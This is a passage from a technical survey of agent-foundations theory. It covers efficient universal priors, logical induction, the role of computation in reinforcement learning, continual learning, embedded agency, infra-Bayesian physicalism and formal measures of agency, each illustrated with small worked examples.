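- It gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions.
- It is rich enough to contain sophisticated models of the real world.
- For every hypothesis, the agent can find a nearly optimal policy in time polynomial in the lengths of the history and of the hypothesis's description.
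- If there are no traps, some learning algorithm is also fast in this sense and has a good regret bound.

The Solomonoff prior has the first two properties. Limiting the running time of its programs, or favouring fast ones as Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior does, typically makes the agent computable but still far too slow. Priors over small MDPs allow fast planning and learning if there are no traps, but they are much too narrow and usually don't favour simple hypotheses.

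Kosoy suspects that time limits work badly because they are unrelated to how programs are put together. She would prefer a language that can combine parts only in ways that keep planning easy, so that every description in it is easy to plan with. Her compositional polytope-MDPs are a first attempt at this, and they rely on two features of everyday planning. A person can plan next month's exercise and next month's research almost separately, and can book a trip to Paris without yet thinking about the escalator at the airport.

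The language starts from small communicating MDPs and has two ways to combine them. One puts independent processes side by side and adds their rewards. If the twenty objects don't affect one another, the planner solves twenty problems with ten states each, or 200 states in all, instead of one problem with 10²⁰ states.

The other combines a slow process with fast ones. The agent's action in the slow process depends on how often it took each action in each state of a fast process since the slow process last moved. Suppose a crew decides every hour whether to run a machine or clean it, and stoppages allow cleaning for at most a fifth of the hours. If the crew spends a share c of its time cleaning, the machine earns 1 − c per day and breaks down overnight with probability 0.5 − 2c. A breakdown takes a day to repair.

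The planner first solves an hourly problem to find which shares of time can be spent cleaning and what reward each share gives. It then treats the share as a single action in a daily problem. Never cleaning gives an average reward of 1/1.5 = 0.67 per day, while cleaning as much as possible gives 0.8/1.1 = 0.73, so the planner chooses c = 0.2 and looks for an hourly schedule that achieves it. Cleaning gives no reward in the hour it happens, and its value comes from the slower process. Kosoy regards this as a formal version of instrumental value, the value something has as a means to an end.

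The possible long-run frequencies in a small MDP form a polytope, a set defined by linear inequalities, so linear programming can handle each level. Kosoy concludes that planning takes time polynomial in the length of the description, provided that the rewards at different levels fit together suitably. Her account is a short sketch and covers only planning. She lists regret bounds for this language, with or without a limit on computation, as an open problem.

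The language is also restrictive. Two machines that share one repairer are not independent, and in many tasks the fast and slow parts do not separate cleanly. Kosoy plans to add more operations, each of which will have to preserve fast planning. She also lists string machines, which build automata out of diagrams from category theory, as a possible starting point.

### Beliefs about computations

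An agent that can't finish every calculation has to guess some of the results, such as whether a certain 1,000-digit number is prime. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this uncertainty. It gives logically equivalent statements the same probability, so the probability that the number is prime must be 0 or 1. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that a reasoner with limited resources cannot be expected to obey the laws of probability, because obeying them takes computation.

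Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, replaces those laws with a condition on a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays 1 if the statement is true. Every day the reasoner sets a price for each share, which serves as its probability for that statement, and a separate process announces newly proved theorems. Traders are strategies that a program can carry out in polynomial time. Logical induction guarantees that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

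Suppose the statements are "digit 10ⁿ of π is a 7" for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If a tenth of them are true and no fast program can find a pattern, the prices must approach 0.1. If they stayed at 0.05, a trader could buy every share and gain an average of 0.05 on each. Prices can also become accurate before proofs are available. If a fast program lists one theorem per day, the price of each theorem on the day it is listed approaches 1 as the days go on, even if its shortest proof is far too long to find by then.

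To meet the condition, the reasoner simulates more and more traders, gives each a limited budget, and looks for prices at which their combined trades make almost no profit. This is possible in principle but extremely slow.

Kosoy thinks that logical induction may be useful but is incomplete as a theory of agents. Its guarantee is about beliefs, while an agent needs to achieve goals. The guarantee holds only in the limit, with no useful convergence rates. The reasoner learns from a fixed sequence of theorems instead of choosing what to investigate, and it doesn't use what it learns to improve how it learns. The theory also places no realistic limit on the reasoner's computation. *ARCHES* adds that logical induction sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do.

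Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply a similar idea to decisions. In their theory, each hypothesis consists of a recommended action and a promised reward. The agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose recommendations yield the high rewards promised.

Suppose that each day an agent can either take 0.5 or bet that a given large number has an even number of prime factors, which pays 1 if correct. One hypothesis recommends betting whenever the number ends in 6 and predicts an average payoff of 0.8. The agent tests this by betting on some of those days. If the bets average 0.8, it has to do at least about as well on such days from then on. If they average 0.5, it can ignore the prediction except for occasional further tests. It never has to factor the numbers or assign consistent probabilities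 to their possible factors.

The agent also never has to simulate itself, so the theory applies when other players predict what it will do. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem about the strategies that such agents can converge to when they play one another. Folk theorems typically allow a wide range of outcomes, so this one is unlikely to settle whether two agents will cooperate. Testing hypotheses infinitely often is also dangerous in environments with traps, for the same reason that asymptotic optimality is.

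### Agents that choose what to compute

Kosoy's metacognitive agents can run programs as well as act in the world. An agent can use an internal channel to choose a program, run it for a while and observe the output. It learns about computations from these results in the same way it learns about its surroundings.

Learning about computations by running programs could help with traps. The agent that has to choose a door in each of 100 rooms gets only one attempt in the building, but it can test any number of door lists in simulation before entering the first room. Running a program rarely does irreversible harm, so an agent that survives long enough can learn most of the computational facts it needs and then use them to approximate the Bayes-optimal plan.

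No program, including the agent, can determine the output of every other program, so the agent's hypotheses about computations are always incomplete. This is one reason to express them as credal sets, as Kosoy does.

She suggests results on learning finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states, as a possible first step. A learner can identify an unknown automaton with polynomially many queries if it can run the automaton on inputs of its choice and gets a counterexample whenever it proposes a wrong description. An agent that predicts the outputs of programs gets such counterexamples from its mistakes. It is an open question whether the agent can plan well with what it learns this way.

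### What extra computation can achieve

Reinforcement learning theory usually treats a policy as a function from states to actions and ignores how long the function takes to compute. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (Ghugare, Bortkiewicz et al., 2026) classifies policies by running time. Let t(n) be a time limit for states described by n bits, and let g(n) be a limit that grows more slowly than t(n)/log t(n), such as n² when t(n) is n³. The paper proves that there is an MDP with an optimal policy that runs within a constant multiple of t(n), while every policy that runs within g(n) does arbitrarily worse.

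In the proof, each state contains the text of a program, followed by padding, and the right action is the opposite of what that program would do in the same state. A policy with enough time can simulate the program and do the opposite, but one with too little time will sometimes encounter a state that contains its own program, where any action it takes is wrong.

Such states are very rare. If programs can have up to 100 bits, a policy's own text comes up about once in 2.5 × 10³⁰ episodes. The loss can be arbitrarily large only because the penalty for a wrong action has no upper limit. If no penalty exceeded 1, the proof would guarantee an average loss of only about 4 × 10⁻³¹. The theorem therefore shows that more time can matter in principle, but not that it matters in ordinary tasks.

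A second theorem applies the same construction to tasks that require a long series of correct actions. A policy with little computation time can memorise the answers to all the short training tasks and still fail on infinitely many longer ones.

The experiments are better evidence about practice. Ghugare and colleagues built a small recurrent network that applies the same block of calculations repeatedly before each action, so it can compute for longer without having more parameters. On the hardest of 31 tasks, going from one repetition to ten raised performance as much as tenfold. They also compared the ten-step network with a standard feedforward network and a deep residual network. These are some of the final success rates on training tasks:

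| Task | Recurrent, ten steps | Deep residual | Feedforward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lights Out puzzle, 3 × 3 | 100% | 84% | 0.5% |
| Lights Out puzzle, 4 × 5 | 72% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Moving four boxes between neighbouring quadrants | 99.6% | 98.8% | 34% |

The amount of computation cannot explain all of this, because the residual network used at least as much as the recurrent one and had about five times as many parameters. The type of block also mattered, since repeating a residual block helped much less than repeating one with gates that control how much of the old state to keep.

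Another test separated the effect of better exploration from that of a better policy. A network with five repetitions learned only from data collected by a one-step network, yet did far better than that network. Most of the benefit therefore came from what the larger computation could represent. Each network used the same amount of computation on every state, although Ghugare and colleagues found that extra computation helped most early in an episode, when the choices were hardest.

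Some basic facts about MDPs also fail when computation is limited. With unlimited computation, an agent that sees the state gains nothing from memory or randomness, but Ghugare and colleagues note that this does not hold for bounded policies. For example, an agent that has spent an hour working out a plan has good reason to remember it.

### Do deep networks already have the right prior?

Kosoy thinks it plausible that deep learning algorithms, such as those that train transformers, already learn under something like a frugal universal prior. If so, developing a theory of deep learning would be another way to discover that prior. She gives this work lower priority because many academics already do it and because a breakthrough might make AI systems much more capable.

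The success of deep networks is some evidence for her suggestion. The larger Lights Out puzzle has over a million configurations for each target, and a small network learned to solve most of its training tasks without being told how the puzzle works. The network had no table of states, so it must have exploited some structure.

But in the same experiment, the success rate on that puzzle ranged from 0.3% to 72% depending on the architecture, even with the same learning algorithm. Deep networks therefore do not all share one prior, and whoever chooses the architecture supplies part of it. A network that does a fixed amount of computation before each action also cannot carry out every plan that can be found in polynomial time, because some of those plans need more computation per action. Repeating a block or writing out intermediate steps removes that particular limit.

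Good results on many tasks suggest that training succeeds on a broad and tractable class of environments, which is encouraging for Kosoy's search. But the results don't identify that class. To prove a regret bound, someone would still have to define the class and show how much data and computation a network needs to learn in it.

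## Learning that never ends

A regret bound compares a learner with the best policy for its environment. This treats learning as a search for that policy, and a learner that has found it has nothing left to learn. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* calls this view a dogma. The other two are the habit of modelling environments in detail without an agreed model of agents, and the assumption that reward can express every goal.

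The paper acknowledges that some learning ends, as when a program masters Go, but argues against treating this as the general case. It proposes to treat learning as adaptation, in which an agent keeps improving and may never reach a solution. It leaves open how to measure progress without a solution and whether regret still applies. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)*, a write-up of a talk on the paper, Hadi finds adaptation the least developed part of the proposal because it is unclear what the agent adapts to and over what timescale.

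### Agents that keep searching

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) had already made part of the idea precise. Its definition starts from a basis, which is any set of policies. A learning rule picks a member of the basis for each history, and the agent takes its next action from that member. The agent reaches the basis if, after some possible history, it behaves like a single member forever, and a continual learning agent is one that never reaches the basis. A problem is one of continual reinforcement learning, relative to a basis, if all the best agents are continual learning agents.

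Suppose a firm calls one of two repairers, A or B, every day. One earns the firm 1 and the other earns it nothing, and each night they swap roles with probability 0.01. The basis contains two policies, "always call A" and "always call B", and each earns 0.5 a day on average. Keeping the same repairer after a success and changing after a failure earns 0.99 a day, and no policy can beat that. This rule follows one basis policy for about 100 days, then the other, and never settles on either. Settling would lower average earnings by 0.49 a day, so every optimal agent keeps searching the basis.

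Abel and colleagues ran a larger version with ten MDPs. The active MDP changed with probability 0.001 at each step, and the agent was not told when it did. They compared two Q-learners. One kept its step size at 0.1, so 22 updates reduce the weight of an old estimate to about a tenth. The other shrank its step size toward zero. If a learner's step size is 1/n after n updates, an estimate based on 10,000 updates needs 90,000 more to fade to a tenth of its weight. The learner with the constant step size earned more reward, which Abel and colleagues call unsurprising.

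### A fixed world that seems to change

The laws of the firm's world never change, since the probability of a swap is always 0.01. A deterministic world can also seem to change if the agent is too small to remember it.

Suppose a mechanic travels round a circuit of 1,000 towns and does 100 jobs in each. One treatment always works in half of the towns, another always works in the rest, and the two kinds of town come in no particular order. A mechanic who could remember every town would, after one lap, know which treatment each one needs and could stop learning. A mechanic who can remember only which treatment to use next will fail half the time by sticking to one, but only about once in 200 jobs by switching after each failure, because about half of the moves lead to a town of the other kind.

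*On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines a bounded agent as one with finitely many internal states. An update rule determines the next state from the current state, the last action and the new observation, and a policy chooses actions from the state alone. The state contains everything about the agent, including its memory and any learned parameters. The forgetful mechanic needs two states. A mechanic who learns which treatment works in each of the 1,000 towns needs more than 10³⁰⁰ states, one for each possible combination.

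In *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, Sutton, Koop and Silver call this continual adjustment tracking. They show, in a small example and in computer Go, that tracking can outperform every algorithm that converges, even when the environment's laws are fixed. Koop's *Investigating Experience* (2008) attributes the advantage to temporal coherence, the tendency of experience to stay similar over short periods. If the mechanic moved to a random town after every job, the last result would be no guide to the next, and tracking would not help.

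Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis (2024) is that real agents are usually in the forgetful mechanic's position, because the world is far more complex than anything they can store. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes maximising long-run average reward subject to a limit on computation. Under this objective, forgetting is harmless if the information will not be useful again. But an agent with the limit typically goes on incurring regret relative to one without it. The forgetful mechanic, for example, keeps losing one job in 200.

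In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) try to derive the need for endless learning without imposing a limit on the agent by hand. Their agent is a finite part of a larger computation, so the world always exceeds it. It seeks to maximise interactivity, which is high when its future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. They prove that an agent seeking a practical version of interactivity is limited by its capacity and does worse if it stops learning. However, this version measures how much continued learning reduces the agent's prediction errors, so an agent whose predictions stop improving scores zero by definition. The theorem therefore does not show that agents with ordinary goals must keep learning.

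### The environment as memory

The mechanic can also leave a chalk mark in each town that shows which treatment worked. From the second lap on, a mechanic who reads the marks makes no mistakes and needs no more memory than before.

*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees the agent made some other particular observation earlier. The chalk mark is an artifact if only the mechanic makes such marks, and only after a success. The paper proves that any history with an artifact and at least two observations can lose one observation without losing information about what comes next. An agent externalises memory if it would need more capacity to perform as well without the artifacts.

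They tested this with agents that learned to find a goal on a 13 × 13 grid. A Q-learner with 16 weights per action that could see the shortest path earned more reward than one with 64 that could not. By their measure, the path replaced up to 48 weights per action. But the experimenters had drawn the path, so it gave the agent information it had not gathered itself. A fading trail left by the agent is a better test of memory. With that trail, the saving was statistically significant at only one of the sizes tested, 256 weights.

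### Regret from where the agent stands

Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, propose a measure for agents that never finish learning. They model the world as a history process, the most general kind of environment, which need not have the Markov property or let the agent return to an earlier situation. The agent summarises its history in finitely many states, and its learning rule repeatedly picks a policy that chooses actions based on the current state.

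A deviation φ is a systematic change to the agent's policies, such as replacing each of them with "always call B". Deviation regret is

(1/T) Σ over t of { G(φ, hₜ₋₁) − G(hₜ₋₁) }

where G(h) is the discounted reward that the agent can expect over the next H steps after history h, and G(φ, h) is what it could expect if it applied the deviation from then on. A good learner's deviation regret approaches zero or less for every deviation in a chosen set.

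If a firm has settled on repairer A, with γ = 0.9 and a long horizon, its ordinary regret grows by 0.49 a day. Its deviation regret against "always call B" is about zero, because each repairer is the good one half the time. If the firm's policies can depend on yesterday's result, the switching rule is also a possible deviation, and the firm's deviation regret against it is about 4.9. So if the set of deviations is too small, deviation regret can be near zero even when an agent has failed to keep learning.

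The two measures differ more when actions have lasting effects. Suppose the firm first had to choose between two towns without any information, can never move, and would earn twice as much per success in the other town. Even if it follows the switching rule perfectly, its ordinary regret grows by 0.99 a day forever, while its deviation regret is zero. Elelimy and colleagues defend this by arguing that we can't judge how well an agent learns from one uninformed choice. They accept that deviation regret cannot rank agents, since different agents end up in different situations. Like γ-regret, it also doesn't penalize an agent for entering a trap.

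Deviation regret accounts for how the environment would respond if the agent acted differently, unlike the hindsight regret that Exp3 minimises. Suppose Alice and a grim-trigger Bob have always cooperated. With γ = 0.9, continuing to cooperate is worth 30 to her and defecting forever is worth 14, so she has no regret about cooperating. But once she has defected, deviation regret no longer counts the cooperation she has lost.

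Whether an agent incurs regret also depends on its horizon, which is set by the discount factor γ. In an example from Elelimy and colleagues, an agent receives a reward of 2 per step in one state and 1 in another, and moving between them gives a reward of −10. With γ = 0.5, an agent in the poorer state has no reason to leave. With γ above about 0.92, it incurs regret by staying.

An agent can estimate its deviation regret from its own experience if it takes every action with at least some fixed probability. The estimate converges to the true value, but may do so very slowly. If that probability is 0.05 and the horizon is ten steps, a single sampled return can receive a weight of about ten trillion.

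Elelimy and colleagues also trained an agent with PPO, a standard algorithm, on a simulated swimmer that never resets. By 20 million steps, the agent was no longer learning successfully in any of the ten runs. Saved versions of its network would almost always have earned more reward from the same situations, so the agent had the capacity for a better policy but failed to keep or recover it.

### Systems that keep learning after release

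Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, apply these ideas to deployed systems. Developers usually train a policy, freeze it, and retrain it when performance drops. Behdin and colleagues argue that a system should keep learning if it cannot reach an optimal policy but still receives a trustworthy reward signal. Its situation will change because of its own actions, outside events, new goals and cases not seen in training. They exempt systems such as a checkers program that has solved the game.

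They cite two commercial examples. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day and completes a cycle of release and data collection every two hours or less. One update made 21% fewer suggestions and raised the acceptance rate by 28%. Lyft's system for matching drivers to riders learns from each match and brought in over $30 million a year in extra revenue.

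These results show that continual learning can work in commercial products, but Behdin and colleagues report no comparison with the same products retrained less often. Cursor's cycle could also be described as very frequent retraining. Behdin and colleagues accept that retraining can count as continual learning, and object mainly when people rather than the agent decide when to retrain.

A frozen policy is easier to test before release, but Behdin and colleagues argue that it may become unsafe as the world changes. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy. These help with gradual decline, but a fallback cannot undo an irreversible mistake made while exploring.

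### Is a learner already a fixed policy?

Abel and colleagues define an agent as a fixed function from histories to actions, so in one sense even a learning agent never changes. They prove that, except in a special case, a continual learning problem is no longer a continual learning problem under some other basis. If the firm's basis includes the switching rule, for example, the best agent can follow that one member of the basis forever.

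*On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* offers two measures that need no basis. One is the smallest number of internal states that could reproduce the agent's behaviour from some time onward. This number never rises, so it eventually stops changing for every bounded agent. For the switching rule it is always two, so by this measure the firm's behaviour has converged from the start, even though the firm never stops changing repairers.

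The other measure, distortion, is the largest difference in expected future reward between two visits to the same internal state. For the switching rule it is zero in the long run. A firm that has settled on A needs only one internal state, but with γ = 0.9 its expected future reward is 9.15 if A was the good repairer yesterday and 0.85 otherwise. Its distortion is therefore 8.3, so by this measure its performance remains unsettled even though it has stopped searching.

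Abel and colleagues reply that the basis is not arbitrary in practice. Someone who builds a neural network chooses a set of policies, one for each setting of the weights, and a rule for moving between them. The definition is therefore useful to designers, but it makes the need for continued learning depend on the agent's parts as well as its environment. Classical theory already allows the best policy to depend on the whole history, so continual reinforcement learning adds no better behaviour to aim for. The new claim is only that a bounded agent cannot always store that behaviour in a form that needs no further updates. Even a network with frozen weights can adapt through its memory of recent inputs, though Behdin and colleagues consider it an open question whether such a finite memory is enough.

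### Do existing theories of change suffice?

Existing methods largely handle the firm's problem. If the swap probability is constant, the environment is a POMDP with two hidden states, and a learner can converge on the switching rule. If swaps come at arbitrary times, known bandit algorithms have regret of about √(LAT) against someone who always calls the right repairer, where L is the number of swaps, A the number of repairers and T the number of days. With one swap every 100 days, this allows a loss of 0.14 a day, ignoring constants and logarithms, which never vanishes but is well below the 0.5 a day lost by settling on one repairer. Robust bandits allow for changes with no known probabilities.

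These theories help less when the agent's actions permanently change the world, or when the comparison policy is too large for the agent to store. Deviation regret addresses the first difficulty by lowering the standard, but the two theorems that Elelimy and colleagues prove concern estimating this regret and do not show that a learner can drive it to zero. When the comparison policy is too large, it is fairer to compare the agent with the best one that fits on the same machine, which is the standard in Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality. Kumar and colleagues set a similar target for agents that run forever, but they offer it as an objective to stimulate research and give no general method for reaching it.

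## Agents as part of the world, and how to recognise one

Nearly every definition so far keeps the agent separate from its environment. The environment affects the agent only through observations, and the agent affects the environment only through actions. *Embedded Agency* illustrates this with Alexei, who sees a video game on a screen and influences it with a controller. Nothing in the game can change his brain, and he can hold the whole game in his head without ever having to think about himself. Theorists call agents like Alexei and AIXI dualistic or Cartesian, after René Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances.

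Emmy, the other character in *Embedded Agency*, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store an exact model of it. She is made of the same parts as everything else, so the world can damage her, rewrite her or contain copies of her. A repair robot is in Emmy's position because a spark from the machine might corrupt its memory and its owner might install new software. AIXI has no hypothesis in which such an event changes how it chooses its actions.

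A choice is also harder to define when the agent is part of the world. Suppose an agent knows its own program and can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The program searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

Let P be the statement "if I take the 5, I get $5, and if I take the 10, I get nothing". If P had a proof, the agent would find it and take the 5. P would then be true, because in logic an "if" statement is true when its condition is false, and the agent does not take the 10. The agent can follow this reasoning to prove that if P is provable, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove P itself. An agent with enough time to search for proofs therefore always takes the $5, and more time doesn't help. Agents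 that use probabilities have a related problem. If an agent is certain that it won't take the 10, its expected reward given that it does is 0/0, which is undefined.

### Putting the agent inside

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) moves the agent into its environment in two stages. In the first, the agent proposes its next program, and the environment returns the program the agent will actually run. This setup covers corrupted memories, upgrades and destruction. It also means that no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run, because for any given agent, an environment that can read programs could give a reward of 1 per step to every agent except that one.

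In the second stage, the environment also does the agent's computing. The designers choose only the initial program π₁, which may have at most l bits, and the best choice maximises V(π₁), where

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ over πₜ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · { γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ) }.

Here πₜ is the content of the agent's part of the world at step t, ρ gives the probabilities of what happens next, u is the utility and γₜ is the weight of step t. Unlike AIXI's formula, this one has no maximum over actions. Once the program is in place, the agent's decisions are events in the world like any others, and Orseau and Ring conclude that only the programmers really choose.

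One example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern called its heart, and utility is the number of steps the heart survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so a good initial square has to develop into something that detects and avoids them. The agent may drift away from its original cells, and its boundary with the environment may disappear.

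Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, accept that this model seems to include every problem of embedded agents, but doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. They study a smaller change to AIXI, which lets it predict its own actions with the same universal prior that it uses for observations. Even when the reward is simply 1 after action 1 and 0 after action 0, some sequences of actions keep this agent from ever becoming permanently confident of the rule. An adversary chooses these actions, and nobody knows whether the agent's own policy would ever produce such a sequence. Rescaling the prior so that its probabilities add up to 1 solves the problem for all deterministic environments.

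Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of agents with reflective oracles, whose hypothesis class includes their own policy. Those agents still have unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how they would reason about improving themselves.

### The observer's privileged position

Kosoy's main objection to Cartesian agents concerns what they count as simple. A physical theory is simple if the equations for its particles or fields are short. AIXI instead looks for short programs that predict its own observations, such as the brightness of each pixel in a camera image. Such a program needs both the laws of physics and "bridge rules", which locate the camera in the universe, translate its state into pixels and turn the agent's commands into movements. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, think the bridge rules probably take more bits to write down than the laws of physics.

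Their example of what goes wrong is a towel thrown over the camera. A program that already outputs pixels needs few extra bits to encode a change in the laws of physics once every pixel is black. If it needs 20, AIXI gives this hypothesis about a millionth of the weight of the one without the change, and no observation counts against it until the camera goes dark. A program written in terms of particles would have to describe a camera and a covering to encode the same exception. If that took 1,000 extra bits, the hypothesis would have a relative weight of 2^(−1,000).

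A Cartesian agent also takes its own existence for granted, so it can't treat that existence as evidence for evolution, even though evolution explains it. Kosoy and Appel raise a more speculative worry about simulations. Someone in another universe might simulate the agent's surroundings in a way that makes the bridge rules unusually short. The agent could then become convinced that it was in the simulation and take some irreversible action to suit the simulator. To do so, it would have to predict in some detail what the simulator wanted.

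A defender of AIXI can reply that 1,000 bits of bridge rules add only around 1,000 mistakes. Kosoy and Appel answer that practical learners may need far more data for each extra bit, as in the password game, and that a single rare mistake can be disastrous. However, they have not proved that an agent without bridge rules would learn any faster.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

In their alternative, infra-Bayesian physicalism, a hypothesis is a credal set over pairs (y, x), where x is a possible state or history of the physical universe and y lists an output for every program under consideration. Hypotheses do not include actions or observations, and x can be expressed in whatever terms suit the physics.

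The agent then works out which programs the universe runs. Roughly, a program is running if something in the physical world depends on its output. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) gives the example of 7 × 9. If someone enters it into a working calculator, or arranges 63 objects in seven rows of nine, the universe has computed the answer.

A construction called the bridge transform makes this precise. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if a certain program outputs 1, and with probability 0.2 if it outputs 0. The two distributions overlap by 0.3, and the transform gives a probability of at most 0.3 that the program is not running. If the lamp always matched the output, the program would certainly be running. The hypothesis must leave the program's output open, which credal sets allow. With a single probability distribution over outputs, the transform would imply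 that nearly every program is always running.

The agent finds itself in the universe in the same way. It knows its own source code, a program that takes a history and outputs an action. A history is real if the universe runs this program on each earlier part of it, and this test replaces the bridge rules. To evaluate a policy, the agent keeps the possibilities in which its program follows that policy on every real history, then takes the worst-case expected loss among them. Two copies of the agent with the same history are the same computation, so the agent chooses for both. The agent dies after a history if the universe never runs its program on a longer one.

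Kosoy and Appel prove that in an ordinary environment that contains no simulations of the agent, every policy has the same loss as in the Cartesian theory. They exclude copies with false memories because an agent that can't trust its memory can't learn. So there is still no guarantee for the robot with the corrupted memory, which Orseau and Ring's model covers.

The loss depends on which programs run and what they output. The donor who wants to prevent malaria can therefore care directly about patients she will never observe, provided that some computation captures what matters about them. Ogren points out that all physicalist agents have loss functions over the same domain, which makes it easy to define when two agents want the same thing. Defining loss this way requires a strong philosophical commitment that a computation has the same value wherever it runs. Such a loss cannot represent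 the preferences of someone who values real diamonds but not perfectly simulated ones.

### The monotonicity principle and its repair

In the original version of the theory, the agent can be sure that a program is running but never that it isn't, because a closer look at the universe might always reveal it somewhere. The agent also judges its actions by their worst-case loss. Suppose the loss is 1 if the universe computes a certain painful experience and 0 if it doesn't. The agent can't rule out that the experience is being computed somewhere, so the worst-case loss is 1 whatever it does, and it has no reason to prevent the experience.

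The loss function of such an agent must never increase when more programs run, a requirement Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. If an agent cares only about being in a red room and being in a green room, experiencing neither must be its worst outcome and experiencing both its best, however unpleasant the rooms are. For selfish agents in general, death is the worst outcome, and an extra copy of the agent never makes things worse. For unselfish agents, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything they care about.

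Most people can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel considered several responses:

- People may not be perfect physicalists, so the theory does not describe them.
- The formalism may be wrong.
- An agent can never be sure that death is final, so its prior over afterlives may make death look better than the worst outcome.
- Perhaps we should accept the principle.

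*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* argues that infra-Bayesianism has the same consequence even without physicalism, given some reasonable extra assumptions, and regards this as a significant flaw.

In 2025, Ogren published a repair whose mathematics he credits to Kosoy. A new "conservative" bridge transform keeps only the possibilities in which the universe runs as little computation as the hypothesis allows. An agent using it can therefore conclude that a program is not running, and the monotonicity principle no longer holds. A physicalist agent can now try to prevent a painful computation, and a selfish one can care about all its copies, whereas before only the best-off copy counted.

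In the first version, making a hypothesis more specific could only rule out possibilities, as it should. Under the repaired version's conservative transform, it can also add some. Suppose there is one program and one possible physical state. If the hypothesis leaves the program's output open, the transform implies that the program is not running. If the hypothesis specifies that the output is 1, the transform implies that the program is running, a possibility that the less specific hypothesis excluded. Kosoy and Appel considered a similar fix in 2021 and expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. Nobody has shown whether it does, because there are no regret bounds for physicalist agents yet. Ogren calls the missing connection to learning theory the biggest hole in the framework. In a later note on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy describes the monotonicity problem as having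 a "seemingly satisfactory" solution.

### Scoring behaviour

If agents are part of the world, we also need a way to tell which parts are agents. Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure gives a policy π the score

Υ(π) = Σ over ν of 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν)

where ν ranges over the computable environments, K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, and V(π, ν) is the expected total reward, which is at most 1. Orseau and Ring object that the measure ignores computation, since the top scorer, AIXI, would compute forever without taking an action.

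The measure favours generality, so it is of little use for assessing specialists. If the rules of chess take 5,000 bits to describe, perfect play adds at most 2^(−5,000) to a program's score. A rock could score higher by "doing nothing", because some very simple environments reward that. The measure also takes the reward from each environment as the goal, so it can't be used to find out what a system is trying to do.

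Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue that we cannot infer an agent's goals from its behaviour alone. Any policy is optimal for the goal of following exactly that policy, whatever the agent believes. A program that nearly always wins at chess may be good at pursuing the goal of winning, or terrible at pursuing the goal of losing. Preferring simple explanations doesn't obviously help, because winning and losing are about equally simple goals.

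### Kosoy's measure of agency

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy replies that a goal explains a policy well if the goal is simple but no simple policy achieves it equally well. Her measure is

g(π) = max over U, M of { min over π′ of K(π′) − K(U, M) }

where U is a computable utility function and M is a universal machine, which determines a Solomonoff prior. The minimum is over policies π′ whose expected utility under that prior is at least as high as π's. In words, the score is the length of the simplest policy that does as well, minus the length of the goal and prior.

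The goal of following exactly policy π no longer gives π a high score, because describing that goal takes about as many bits as describing π, and the two terms cancel. The same subtraction keeps complicated but aimless policies from scoring high. A device that plays out a million stored coin tosses has a very long description, but so does any goal that singles out those tosses. Kosoy conjectures that randomly generated policies have low scores on average.

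These made-up lengths show how the measure treats three systems:

| System | Goal and prior | Simplest policy that does as well | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, "stay put" | 10 bits | 10 bits | 0 |
| Thermostat, "stay near 20°C" | 60 bits | 70 bits | 10 |
| Chess program, "win", unlimited time per move | 5,000 bits | 5,300 bits | 300 |
| Chess program, "win", one second per move | 5,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | 995,000 |

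A policy's score can never exceed its own length, so no choice of goal can give the short policies of the rock or the thermostat a high score. The score also rules out interpreting the chess program as secretly wanting to lose, because a 20-bit policy of always resigning achieves that goal at least as well, which gives a difference of −4,980.

The two rows for the chess program show a weakness that a reader pointed out in the comments on Kosoy's post. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, and a short program can play perfect chess by searching every line of play to the end, given unlimited time. A strong chess program's million bits of chess knowledge therefore add little to its score. The same problem affects agents in general. A short program can approximate AIXI extremely closely if it runs for long enough, but its score would still be low. Kosoy agreed and called the definition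 a toy model. She expects a realistic version to penalise computing time as well as program length, ideally using the frugal universal prior that she hopes to find. The last row of the table assumes that such a version exists.

### A rival that counts policies

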